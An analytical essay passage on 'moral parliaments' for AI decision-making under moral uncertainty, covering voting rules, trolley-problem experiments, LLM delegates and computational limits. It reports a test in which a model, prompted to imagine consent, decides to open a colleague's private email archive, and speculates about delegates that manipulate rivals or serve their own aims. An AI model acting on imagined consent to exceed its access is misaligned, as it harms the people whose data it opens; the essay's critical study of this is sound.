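Suppose an AI has 55% credence in one theory and 45% in a rival. It could carry out an inquiry, such as a long study of moral arguments, that is equally likely to raise its credence in the first theory to 70% or lower it to 40%. The theory's expected share of seats is still 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. But under majority rule, its chance of controlling the parliament falls from 100% to 50%, so its delegates have reason to block the inquiry and the votes to do so. Under proportional chances voting, the theory has a 55% chance of winning now and the same chance, on average, after the inquiry, so its delegates have no reason to block it.

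Blocking the inquiry would lower the expected choiceworthiness of the AI's decision. If the AI must choose between the two theories' top-ranked options, each worth 1 on its own theory and 0 on the other, the best choice now has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.55. After the inquiry, the best choice would have 0.7 or 0.6, an average of 0.65.

MacAskill and colleagues use the same reasoning to put a value on moral information, meaning anything that ought to change someone's moral beliefs. They imagine the head of a foundation choosing how to give away $10 million. For every $100, she can provide a year of healthy human life by funding bed nets, or free 3,800 hens from cages for a year by funding campaigns. She has 99% credence that better conditions for hens have no value, and 1% credence that a year without a cage is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. The nets would provide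 100,000 years of healthy life. The campaigns would be worth 3.8 million such years if the second view is true, so their expected value is 38,000. If she learned the truth before giving, there would be a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, and at $100 a year she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

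Because certainty is unavailable, they also calculate the value of less reliable information. If the balance of philosophical argument were right 90% of the time, she should pay up to $2.3 million to learn what it favours. At 75%, she should pay up to about $300,000. At 70%, she should pay nothing, because no answer would change her decision.

A parliament might refuse to fund a study even if it would settle the question. The foundation head would have 99 delegates who are sure that cages don't matter and one who is sure that they do. To the 99, the study wastes money that could buy nets. Plant recognises that his own bargaining approach has this difficulty, because each representative is certain of her theory and has nothing to learn. In his example, someone with 40% credence in theory A and 60% in theory B suspects that studying philosophy would leave her with 50% in each. Plant writes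 that A's representative would oppose the study, but on his figures A gains credence and B loses it. The figures are also a problem because someone who expects the evidence to move her to 50% should already be at 50%. The inquiry that could lead to either 70% or 40% avoids this problem and still gives the majority a reason to oppose it.

The delegates' certainty might even lead them to support the inquiry, if they trust it to follow the evidence. Suppose the delegates for the theory with 55% calculate the odds assuming their theory is true. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the inquiry will leave it with 70% is then 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.55, or 64%, and they expect an average of 59 seats. The rival's delegates, reasoning in the same way, expect to go from 45 seats to 50. Under proportional chances voting, both sides would welcome the inquiry because each expects it to prove them right. Under majority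 rule, the 55 delegates would still oppose it, since their chance of keeping control would fall from 100% to 64%.

Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, who would benefit from learning. If they held 12 of the 100 seats and the two theories shared the rest in proportion, the larger theory would have about 48 delegates and could no longer block the inquiry alone. But the undecided delegates would hold the balance of power, and someone would have to decide how they vote on everything else.

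### Entrenchment and repeal

A majority that fears losing seats can block an inquiry, but it might also fix the number of seats permanently or stop the AI from hearing certain arguments. It might also rush to carry out its most controversial plans while it still has the votes. If those plans are irreversible, the inquiry will come too late to affect them. Delegates who believe in Bostrom's imaginary lottery would see less reason to do any of this, because they do not realise that a majority guarantees victory.

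Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should be able to repeal its decisions. If a simple majority can repeal whatever a simple majority passed, the parliament could repeatedly adopt and abandon a theory's policies as credence in that theory moves between 49% and 51%, causing disruption each time. Requiring a 60% vote to repeal a decision would prevent this. But delegates for a theory that held 51% of the seats for a single session could then pass a policy that would stay in force even if 59% of delegates later opposed it. An expiry date would limit that power, since the policy would lapse unless a majority renewed it.

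Repeal rules don't help with decisions that the AI can't undo, and they may encourage such decisions, because repeated votes favour whichever side wants something irreversible. Suppose a parliament votes each year on whether to clear an ancient forest. The delegates who want to clear it need to win only once. If they have an independent 10% chance of a majority each year, the chance that the forest will be gone within 22 years is about 90%. Deciding by lottery each year would have the same effect if 10% of delegates always proposed clearing it.

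### Maximal lotteries

Brandl and colleagues study a voting rule that picks an option at random only when no option beats or ties with all the others. The odds come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. A player's score is the percentage of delegates who prefer her option to her opponent's, minus the percentage who prefer her opponent's. A maximal lottery is a set of odds for naming each option that gives a player an average score of at least zero, whatever her opponent names. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes it as a lottery that an adversary cannot beat by choosing a different one. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it efficiently.

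In Newberry and Ord's cycle, each option gets a one-in-three chance. A player who named A more often than that would lose on average to an opponent who always named C. In Jason's case, A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 40. The maximal lottery gives A a 20% chance and B and C 40% each. Against an opponent who always names A, the player loses 40 points when she draws B and gains 40 when she draws C, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even on average against an opponent who always names B or always names C.

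*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a way to approximate the same odds without calculating them. An urn holds balls, each labelled with an option. A delegate chosen at random draws two balls, picks the option she prefers and relabels the other ball to match. She returns both to the urn, and another delegate takes a turn. Occasionally, someone gives a ball a random label so that no option disappears for good. In the three-way cycle, if A becomes common, C wins more of the draws and spreads, which then helps B. Over many rounds, each option wins about a third of the time.

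The method has several advantages. An option that beats every other option is certain to win. If two groups of delegates would choose the same lottery separately, they also choose it together. Adding copies of one option does not change the other options' chances. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that, within a broad class of rules, only maximal lotteries satisfy these last two conditions and a weak requirement about majority winners. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning.

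But a maximal lottery doesn't depend on how strongly the delegates feel. With two options it works like majority rule, so a theory's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 100% when its share passes 50%. The delegates with 55% would still have reason to block the inquiry. In Jason's case, the lottery gives C no better chance than B, although MacAskill and colleagues think C is clearly the right choice. And if the draw selects A, 70% of the delegates would vote to replace A with C, so the parliament must forbid a second vote.

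Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries are better suited to repeated decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, because luck evens out over time. A superintelligence choosing its successor might hold only one lottery. They also point out that the odds can be used as shares of a budget or of time, which avoids chance but works only when the AI can divide what it is deciding about.

### Supermajorities, fixed agendas and single sessions

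A supermajority rule prevents some cycles by requiring more votes for each change. In a cycle of three options, a delegate can support at most two of the three changes, so the changes cannot all have more than two-thirds support. In a cycle of 100 options, however, every change could have 99% support. An AI with a long list of plans would have to require near unanimity to rule out every cycle.

A high threshold makes irreversible acts harder to approve, but inaction can be irreversible too. If a species will die out unless the AI intervenes, a two-thirds rule could let a third of the delegates block the intervention. Delegates may also still have reason to oppose inquiry. A theory with 70% of the seats has control under this rule, and an inquiry equally likely to leave it with 85% or 55% would give it a 50% chance of losing that control.

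Fixing the agenda in advance prevents anyone from reordering the votes after learning how the delegates will vote, but the order still affects the outcome. If delegates vote sincerely, the last option in a three-way cycle wins. A random order would give each of Jason's applicants a one in three chance, regardless of his credences. A fixed agenda also prevents the AI from considering an option it discovers later. This matters more when the AI can never revisit the decision, since the missing option might have been the best.

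The most drastic remedy is Newberry and Ord's single session, which would settle everything the AI will ever do. With no later votes, the parliament could not reverse a policy or cycle through several. But the delegates would have to choose among complete plans for the future, and majority preferences among those plans could still form a cycle. The decision would also be irreversible, even though it would rest on the AI's earliest credences and give no delegates to moral theories discovered later.

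The parliament could adopt a plan that depends on what the AI learns, such as completing the inquiry and then following whichever theory has more credence. Under majority rule, a side with 55% of the seats would reject that plan and permanently adopt its own favourite. Delegates who bargain might accept the plan. If each side assumes that its own theory is true, the larger expects a 64% chance of getting its way after the inquiry and the smaller expects 67%, compared with 55% and 45% in a lottery based on their present seats. The agreement would have to remain binding after the inquiry, when the losing side would still have at least 30% of the seats and a strong reason to ask for another vote.

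## Systems built so far and what they showed

Bostrom could stipulate that his delegates represent their theories faithfully and believe a lottery will decide each vote, but anyone who builds a parliament has to make software behave that way. Researchers have tried small neural networks that learn how to vote and, more recently, language models that represent a moral theory.

### Networks that learn to vote

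Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program normally has one reward, but they gave each moral theory its own because they doubted that utilitarianism and deontology can be measured in the same unit. They also had to account for how each action affects later choices, since philosophers usually compare complete options, whereas a trained agent acts one small step at a time.

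Under the principle of proportional say, a theory's influence should depend on the credence assigned to it, not on the scale of its scores. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for every theory. The system then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network. At every step, the networks vote for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted total. Each network's votes draw down its budget, and a network that uses up its budget cannot vote for the rest of the episode. Through training, each network learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory. Ideally, the networks reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes. The rule is named after this equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution.

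Multiplying votes by credence, and not budgets, avoids rewarding a designer for splitting a theory into variants when each extra vote uses more of the budget than the last. Suppose credence sets the budgets, at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and casting *v* votes uses *v*² of a budget. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6, or 0.77 votes, and deontology √0.4, or 0.63. If a designer splits deontology into two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, together they can cast 2√0.2, or 0.89 votes, and win.

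In variance voting, the system calculates the votes instead of letting the networks choose them. It estimates how much choiceworthiness each theory would assign to everything that follows an action, given how the agent will actually behave afterwards. It then rescales these estimates so that every theory has the same variance, as MacAskill and colleagues propose, weights them by credence and adds them up. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively calculate the variance across the options in a single decision, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets.

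### Four trolley problems

They tested both rules on trolley problems set in small grids. In the basic version, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. X varied from 1 to 10 during training. Three other versions added complications.

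| Version | What the agent can do | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley onto one person | The likelier theory wins, whatever X is | Diverts more readily as X rises |
| Double | Divert it onto two people, or push a large man in front of it | Never diverts it as a compromise | Diverts it when the credences are close |
| Guard | Push the man, but only after lying to a guard | Almost never lies without pushing | Almost never lies without pushing |
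| Doomsday | Divert it onto one person, or harm a huge number of people | Same decisions as in the classic version | Does nothing more often than in the classic version |

Nash voting ignored the stakes in the classic trolley problem because saving votes gains a network nothing when it can influence only one decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing the stakes of the second, the networks saved votes if the first endangered few people. This fits the earlier argument that a parliament needs a longer agenda to respond to stakes.

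Variance voting responds to stakes even in a single decision, but its verdict depends on the other dilemmas in training. In a simplified version with one choice per episode, the rule divides the strength of each theory's preference by its typical strength across training. If X is the number of people on the track, the utilitarian preference for diverting the trolley has strength X − 1, which is typically about 5.2 when X is spread evenly from 1 to 10. The deontological preference always has strength 1. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead, the threshold would be about 58. Whether an agent saves ten people can therefore depend on how large the disasters in its training were.

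In the double trolley problem, utilitarianism scores pushing the man at −1, diverting the trolley at −2 and doing nothing at −X. The deontological theory scores them at −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when X is large, but under Nash voting the agent always took the action that the more probable theory scored highest. After Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against opponents whose theory varied from episode to episode, the agent sometimes compromised. Bostrom's imaginary lottery relies on a similar uncertainty.

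The doomsday action had the same effect as the rat research in Abdullah's grant programme. Both theories rejected it, with scores of −300 and −10, but including it weakened the utilitarian vote to divert the trolley. Leaving out dominated options would solve this case too, unless a third theory with a tiny credence favoured doomsday.

The guard version exposed an error that arises only when decisions come in sequence. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian estimates were calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. The agent often lied to the guard so that it could push the man, and then the deontological side outvoted the push. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Both voting rules largely avoid this error by learning from what the agent actually does next.

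Nash voting was often unstable during training. When the agent faced the double version twice in a row, its decisions kept changing, and it is unclear whether any stable equilibrium exists. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and for unstable runs they published the results they judged most representative. Variance voting was more stable, but they constructed a small problem in which it cycles forever between two actions. Whichever action the agent adopts, the situations it then meets change the variances enough to favour the other.

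### Theories that read text

The researchers wrote the few scores on these grids by hand. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, instead trained three copies of a language model to judge short descriptions of actions, using examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal credence, equalised the variances and maximised expected choiceworthiness.

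On a test of common-sense moral judgements, the three models were right 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, and the combination was right 82.3% of the time. But combining classifiers that make different mistakes usually improves accuracy, whether or not they represent moral theories. Common sense is also an odd standard for theories that are supposed to correct it. And the utilitarian model was hardly utilitarian, since its labellers had considered only the wellbeing of the person described, not of everyone affected.

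Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined model with Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgements. The combined model matched the students' judgements in 14 of 16 cases, and Delphi matched them in 13. All three thought neither model would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed an automated moral parliament as a research goal, and proponents of the idea later designed a version in which delegates can revise one another's proposals. Each delegate represents deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics and consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory. Each answer circulates until the modifiers of all the other delegates have edited it. The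 answer with the highest credence-weighted score then wins.

Training would reward a modifier for answers that suit its own theory and for answers that suit all the theories. It would get a bonus for producing the top-scoring answer, but only if that answer still fitted its own theory well enough. This condition is meant to stop a delegate from abandoning its theory to please the others. The proposal also describes delegates who debate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the procedure it specifies instead uses range voting on answers that the delegates have edited.

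The proponents tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with scores that people had chosen for each of three theories, then asked for scores on 20 more. The squared errors totaled 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. Without the examples, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6, and the proponents say that in this case each model gave one score for all three theories.

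The test is weak evidence that the evaluators could tell the theories apart, despite the average reduction of 57%. Most of the human scores were high, so a program that answered 0.8 for every theory on every question would have had a total of 3.66, which is better than ChatGPT's result with examples. The test provides no evidence about whether the delegates would reach good compromises.

### Language models that play a part

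A simpler way to make a delegate is to describe a moral view in a language model's prompt. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), for example, contains a short prompt for a strict Kantian, which instructs the model to treat acts such as lying as wrong however good the consequences.

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built a system in which six such personas debate a medical dilemma. He ran two debates with the same facts. The first panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, who bases morality on relationships and responsibilities of care. In the second, a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser took their places. The second debate focused more on legal risk, public trust and moral injury, and the four personas who took part in both ended up with different positions than in the first.

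New members should be able to change a parliament's decision, but not what the other members' theories imply. The four personas behaved like good delegates if they moved to reach a compromise, but stopped representing their theories if the newcomers persuaded them. With only one debate per panel, some of the difference could be chance.

Discussion can shift a verdict even when all participants are identical. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical agents approved of breaking moral norms more than the same model did alone. This happened with six different models. A parliament of such agents might become more utilitarian even if its seats stayed the same.

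The rules of debate also vary. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models take turns giving verdicts and stop when they agree, so the second speaker knows the first one's verdict before giving its own. The system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) lets the user choose the adjudicator's ethical framework. This makes the moral assumptions visible, but the adjudicator then judges by a single framework, much as one would under My Favourite Theory.

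Training may produce more reliable delegates than prompting. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason according to one theory, then tested them with prompts that mentioned no theory. The untrained model's agreement scores were 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarian training worked almost perfectly, leaving scores of only 0.014 for deontology and 0.022 for virtue ethics. The model trained in deontology still scored 0.265 for utilitarianism and 0.079 for virtue ethics. Training in virtue ethics produced no improvement.

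Unequal fidelity could matter as much as the number of seats. Suppose these three models fill the 40 utilitarian, 30 Kantian and 30 virtue-ethics seats in Hendrycks's parliament, and each score is the share of votes that a model casts for a theory's preferred option. The utilitarian options would get 0.4 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.265 + 0.3 × 0.207, or about 53% of the votes, which is a majority with only 40% of the credence. The scores may not translate directly into votes, but a designer would need to check for this effect before relying on the seat count.

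### One model imagines the negotiation

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, use what they call virtual bargaining, in which a single model imagines what everyone affected would agree to. They prompt the model to list the people involved and the possible actions, simulate a negotiation among those people with perfect information and unlimited time, and then treat the result as the moral answer.

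In one test case, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project, but the email is in the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who cannot be reached. Saving the project would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus and secure Chloe's job for two years. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when prompted simply for a verdict and when prompted to apply ordinary rules. With the bargaining prompt, it decided that Chloe would consent.

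Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 cases involving AI agents. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would do serious harm for a small gain, as when an agent opens confidential genetic data to save 15 minutes on a footnote. Models prompted to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models prompted to use virtual bargaining were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. When the prompt let models choose between the two methods, both accuracy and length fell in between.

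These results show that current models can follow instructions to look for mutual benefit. They are weaker evidence that the models reach the right moral answer, because Levine and colleagues defined that answer as the one that produces mutual benefit. It was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one, so the test had few cases in which Chloe's consent would be in doubt. An assistant that can act on consent it has only imagined would need testing on such cases.

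The test also differed from a moral parliament in that the imagined parties were people with interests, not theories with credences, and one model wrote all their arguments. The prompt did not specify what would happen if the parties failed to agree, although the formal version of the proposal uses the Nash product, which requires a disagreement point. Levine and colleagues suggest that separate models could debate on behalf of different stakeholders, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the result, but they did not test this.

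### Verdicts that change with the wording

A delegate needs to give the same verdict when someone describes the same situation differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether language models do this, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the central conflict, and four other models judged who was at fault.

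The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last two columns come from a smaller test of 100 original posts, in which only the instructions varied.

| Model | Same post, asked again | Trivial edits | Different point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
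| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Trivial edits, such as mentioning the weather, made little difference beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, with third-person narration changing 27.3% of verdicts. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the verdict changes reversed the judgment of whether the narrator was to blame.

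When van Nuenen and Sachdeva presented a dilemma without asking for a verdict, the result differed from the original verdict 55% of the time. That figure is less reliable because another model had to infer the verdict from free-form advice. Two people who did the same task agreed on only 66% of the responses.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the post ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three models switched to blaming him. In a separate test, models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, in 19.4% of cases.

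The models were giving their own opinions, so these percentages do not directly measure how a delegate would behave. A prompt that specifies a theory might make a model's answers more consistent by making clear which facts matter. Some changes in the answers could also be legitimate. A virtue ethicist might treat the man's confidence as evidence about his character, although it doesn't affect how anxious his girlfriend will be. But whether a story is in the first or third person should not matter under either theory if the facts are the same.

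Delegates as inconsistent as these models could have a large effect on a parliament. Suppose a single model casts all the votes of a theory with 55% of the seats, and a change in point of view reverses its choice between two options 24% of the time. Under majority rule, the parliament's decision would reverse just as often, even though credences in the moral theories stayed the same. Whoever described the options could try several wordings and submit the one that produced the result they wanted.

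Designers could put each question to a delegate in many wordings and use its most common answer. This would reduce random variation but not correct a bias that all the wordings share. They could also test a delegate on pairs of descriptions that its theory must treat alike. This test seems more useful, since a delegate can give the same answer to every wording and still misrepresent its theory.

### Longer sessions, real stakes and stronger delegates

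Ecoffet and Lehman fixed their agents' credences and reset their voting budgets after at most two trolley problems. A parliament that ran for years would give delegates time to discover strategies that a short test cannot reveal. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the possibility, which they did not investigate, that a network might learn to create situations in which its rivals have much to lose, so that they use all their votes to prevent disaster and have none left for later decisions.

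These systems' mistakes harmed nobody, because the trolley existed only on a grid and Chloe's archive was fictional. If a parliament controlled a real archive or power station, people would have a reason to mislead its delegates, and an error might be irreversible.

The designers could also recognise most failures because they had written the scores on the grids and chosen the right answers to the test cases. But if a delegate more capable than its designers drew a surprising conclusion from utilitarianism, they might not be able to tell whether the conclusion followed from the theory, came from a mistake or served the delegate's own aims.

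Even a simple network that learns from the results of its votes could detect that Bostrom's imaginary lottery never takes place.

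## Whether a superintelligence could compute the outcome

The programs in Ecoffet and Lehman's grid worlds chose among a few actions at a time. A superintelligence would have many more options and might have to choose before they changed. To work out what its parliament would decide, it would have to list the options, predict what each would lead to, and score the results under each moral theory. Then it would have to find the agreement the delegates would reach, or count their votes.

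### Options, predictions and scores

In Rethink Priorities' tool, delegates vote on every possible division of a budget, down to a chosen level of detail. If nine projects share the budget in steps of 10%, there are 43,758 possible divisions. The options also multiply when a parliament settles yes-or-no issues together, because each new issue doubles the number of possible packages. The table shows how long a computer would take to examine every option at a billion per second.

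| What the parliament decides | Number of options | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine projects, in steps of 10% | 43,758 | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| Nine projects, in steps of 1% | 3.5 × 10^11 | 6 minutes |
| 40 yes-or-no issues | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| Which of 20 actions to take, and in what order | 6.6 × 10^18 | 210 years |
| 100 yes-or-no issues | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

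A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more yes-or-no issues in the same time.

The table also allows only a billionth of a second per option, which is far too little if the computer has to predict what the option would do to the world. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reviews what computer scientists have proved about such predictions. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing how some events make others more or less likely. The calculation is quick if the events form a simple chain, but when many events depend on many others, no known method is quick in every case, even for an approximate answer.

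Planning can also be intractable. Stenseke describes a kindergarten manager with fewer babysitters than children. An unattended child may get into mischief, and the manager doesn't know what that child is doing. Finding the best schedule for the babysitters is intractable in general, and so is finding one guaranteed to be close to the best. An AI that oversees many projects with limited attention would have the same problem.

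Once the AI has its predictions, scoring the options takes comparatively little computation. A hundred theories and 43,758 options require about 4.4 million scores. But some theories need more predictions than others. Stenseke cites a study by Lindner and others, who found that a computer can check whether a plan is permissible under certain deontological theories in time proportional to the size of the problem. The same check for utilitarianism is intractable in general. Rules are only quick to apply if the AI can recognise the situations they cover. To apply a rule against lying, for example, it must decide whether a misleading silence counts as a lie.

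Kantian delegates might know exactly which plans they oppose, while utilitarian delegates vote on rough estimates, and this could affect the balance of a parliament. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest estimated score will tend to pick one whose score it has overestimated. The utilitarians would then get less from the chosen plan than their share of seats suggests, even though the credences had not changed.

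Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is right if a perfect machine must find the best option in every case. This doesn't settle how good an imperfect machine could be. People have to make the same predictions with much less computing power.

### Rules that are hard to count

Plurality is the easiest rule to apply, because a computer reads each ballot once. For the Borda rule, the computer must sort the options for each theory, and the work grows only slightly faster than the number of options. Rethink Priorities ran the Borda rule on single projects because it considered a round-robin tournament among all possible allocations extremely complex. If allocations varied in steps of 10%, the tournament would have about 957 million contests, but sorting gives the same Borda scores without a tournament. Even with steps of 1%, one theory's scores would take up about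 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre could handle.

Other rules are much harder to compute. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking of all the options that agrees most often with the delegates' rankings, counting one agreement each time a delegate ranks a pair of options in the same order. Dodgson's rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, selects the option that would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the delegates' ballots to beat every other option.

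Both rules select C in the case of Jason, whose three theories rank his job applicants in a cycle. MacAskill and colleagues also think Jason should hire C. Under Kemeny's rule, the ranking C, A, B gets 180 points, and no other ranking gets more than 160. Under Dodgson's rule, C needs 11 swaps, while A and B each need 21.

A computer has six rankings to compare when there are three applicants, and 2.4 × 10^18 when there are 20. *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proves that finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard.

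NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time. If they are right, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

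Having only a few theories doesn't necessarily make a parliament's outcome easy to compute. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* reports that Dodgson's rule is manageable when the number of voters is fixed. But *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with only four voters, and adds a proof for seven. Four equally likely theories would therefore be enough to make Kemeny's rule hard if they ranked a long list of plans.

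A superintelligence could not escape this limit by being more intelligent, because the limit comes from the problem and would apply to any ordinary computer. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a typical case, or one with only ten options, need not be hard. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* mentions a simple shortcut for Dodgson's rule that is guaranteed to find the winner with high frequency. A very capable system would probably discover better shortcuts, though it might not be able to prove that a particular answer was correct.

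A superintelligence could also use a voting rule that is easier to compute. Maximal lotteries are easy to compute and arguably fair, though they leave some decisions to chance. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation, but this depends on what counts as fair.

### When a bargain is easy to find

The Nash bargaining solution is easy to compute if the parliament can use lotteries or divide a resource as finely as it likes. Any mixture of two available outcomes is then also available. The solution maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and this sum has no local maximum lower than its overall maximum. A computer that keeps making small improvements will therefore reach the best outcome, or get as close to it as anyone needs. This is called a convex optimisation problem. *Convex Program Duality, Fisher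 Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) explains that maximising the Nash product becomes a convex problem, solvable in polynomial time, when items can be divided among people.

A lottery over 40 yes-or-no issues needs only 40 probabilities, one for each issue, instead of one for each of the 10^12 packages, if every theory's score for a package is the sum of its scores for the separate decisions. But decisions often interact. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes are each delicious but disgusting together, so rating the ingredients one by one does not reveal the best salad. When decisions interact, even finding the package that scores highest under a single theory can be NP-hard.

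Ruling out lotteries also makes the problem harder. Suppose two equally likely theories disagree about five issues, which are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points to whichever theory wins them, and the disagreement point is 0 for both. The best package gives one theory the issues worth 8 and 7 and the other theory the rest, so each gets 15 points and the product is 225. A simple method is to go through the issues from largest to smallest and give each to the theory that is behind. The totals are then 17 and 13, and the product is 221.

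The simple method comes within 2% of the best product, 225, but it decides at least two of the five issues differently from any package that achieves it. If one of those issues were whether to build a successor AI, the choice between the packages would make a very large practical difference. Someone who accepts the formula has little reason to complain, because the packages are almost equally good by that standard, but people affected by the decision might reasonably want to know that it depended on which shortcut the AI used.

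With five issues, a computer can check all 32 packages. With many issues and many parties, *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* (Lee, 2015) proves that there is a limit to how close to the best package a quick method can be guaranteed to get, assuming again that NP contains problems with no quick solution. If the number of parties is fixed and each party's scores add up across items, *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023) cites methods that get as close as one likes in polynomial time.

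These results are about dividing goods between people, whereas the theories in a parliament must all share the outcome of its decision. The hardness also applies to parliaments, because an issue that only one theory can win is like a good that only one person can own. The encouraging results may apply less completely, because they use the original formula without credences.

### One session for everything

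Newberry and Ord's most ambitious parliament would meet once and settle everything the agent will ever do. They describe that decision as "intractably complex", and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the equivalent bargaining model "completely impractical". All four had human decision-makers in mind. A superintelligence could handle much larger sessions than a person could. It could examine every package of decisions on 40 issues in minutes if it already had the scores, and it could bargain over many thousands of issues that don't interact.

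A plan for everything the AI will ever do is harder to compute, because later decisions depend on what it learns. Suppose the AI makes ten yes-or-no decisions and learns the answer to one yes-or-no question between each decision and the next. A complete plan needs an instruction for each decision after every possible sequence of earlier answers, which makes 1,023 instructions and 2^1,023, or about 10^308, possible plans. An agent with a single theory can avoid listing them by working backwards from the last decision. Delegates who bargain cannot treat each branch separately, because one may concede a decision that follows a yes in exchange for control of the decision that follows a no.

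There may also be no last decision to work back from. Stenseke cites a proof that finding the best plan is undecidable for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and whose plans have no time limit. No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. More intelligence would not change that, although particular cases might still be easy.

The AI would also have to predict its own later decisions. It could avoid some of this by binding itself to the plan, but then it could not act on moral theories it discovers afterwards. If it remains free to reconsider, predicting a later decision exactly may take as much work as making it, and the later version of the AI may have better methods than the one making the prediction. The prediction can also change the result. If delegates in a later session read a forecast that they will reject a project, they might improve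 the project and then approve it.

Prediction becomes circular when a superintelligence has copies. If one copy runs a hospital and another runs the power grid that supplies it, what each should do depends on what the other will do. Exact copies with the same information would reach the same decision, so one calculation could serve for both, but copies in different places soon have different information. Superintelligence therefore weakens the objection to large sessions, but the objection to a single session that covers everything remains.

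### Many copies and one agreement

An AI could instead let each copy hold its own small parliament, but the results might not match what a single parliament would have chosen. Suppose one copy faces only Jenny's choice about killing and another faces only her choice of charity. Neither copy's delegates have anything to trade, so under the Nash formula each copy tosses a coin, even though both theories would have preferred a deal across the two choices.

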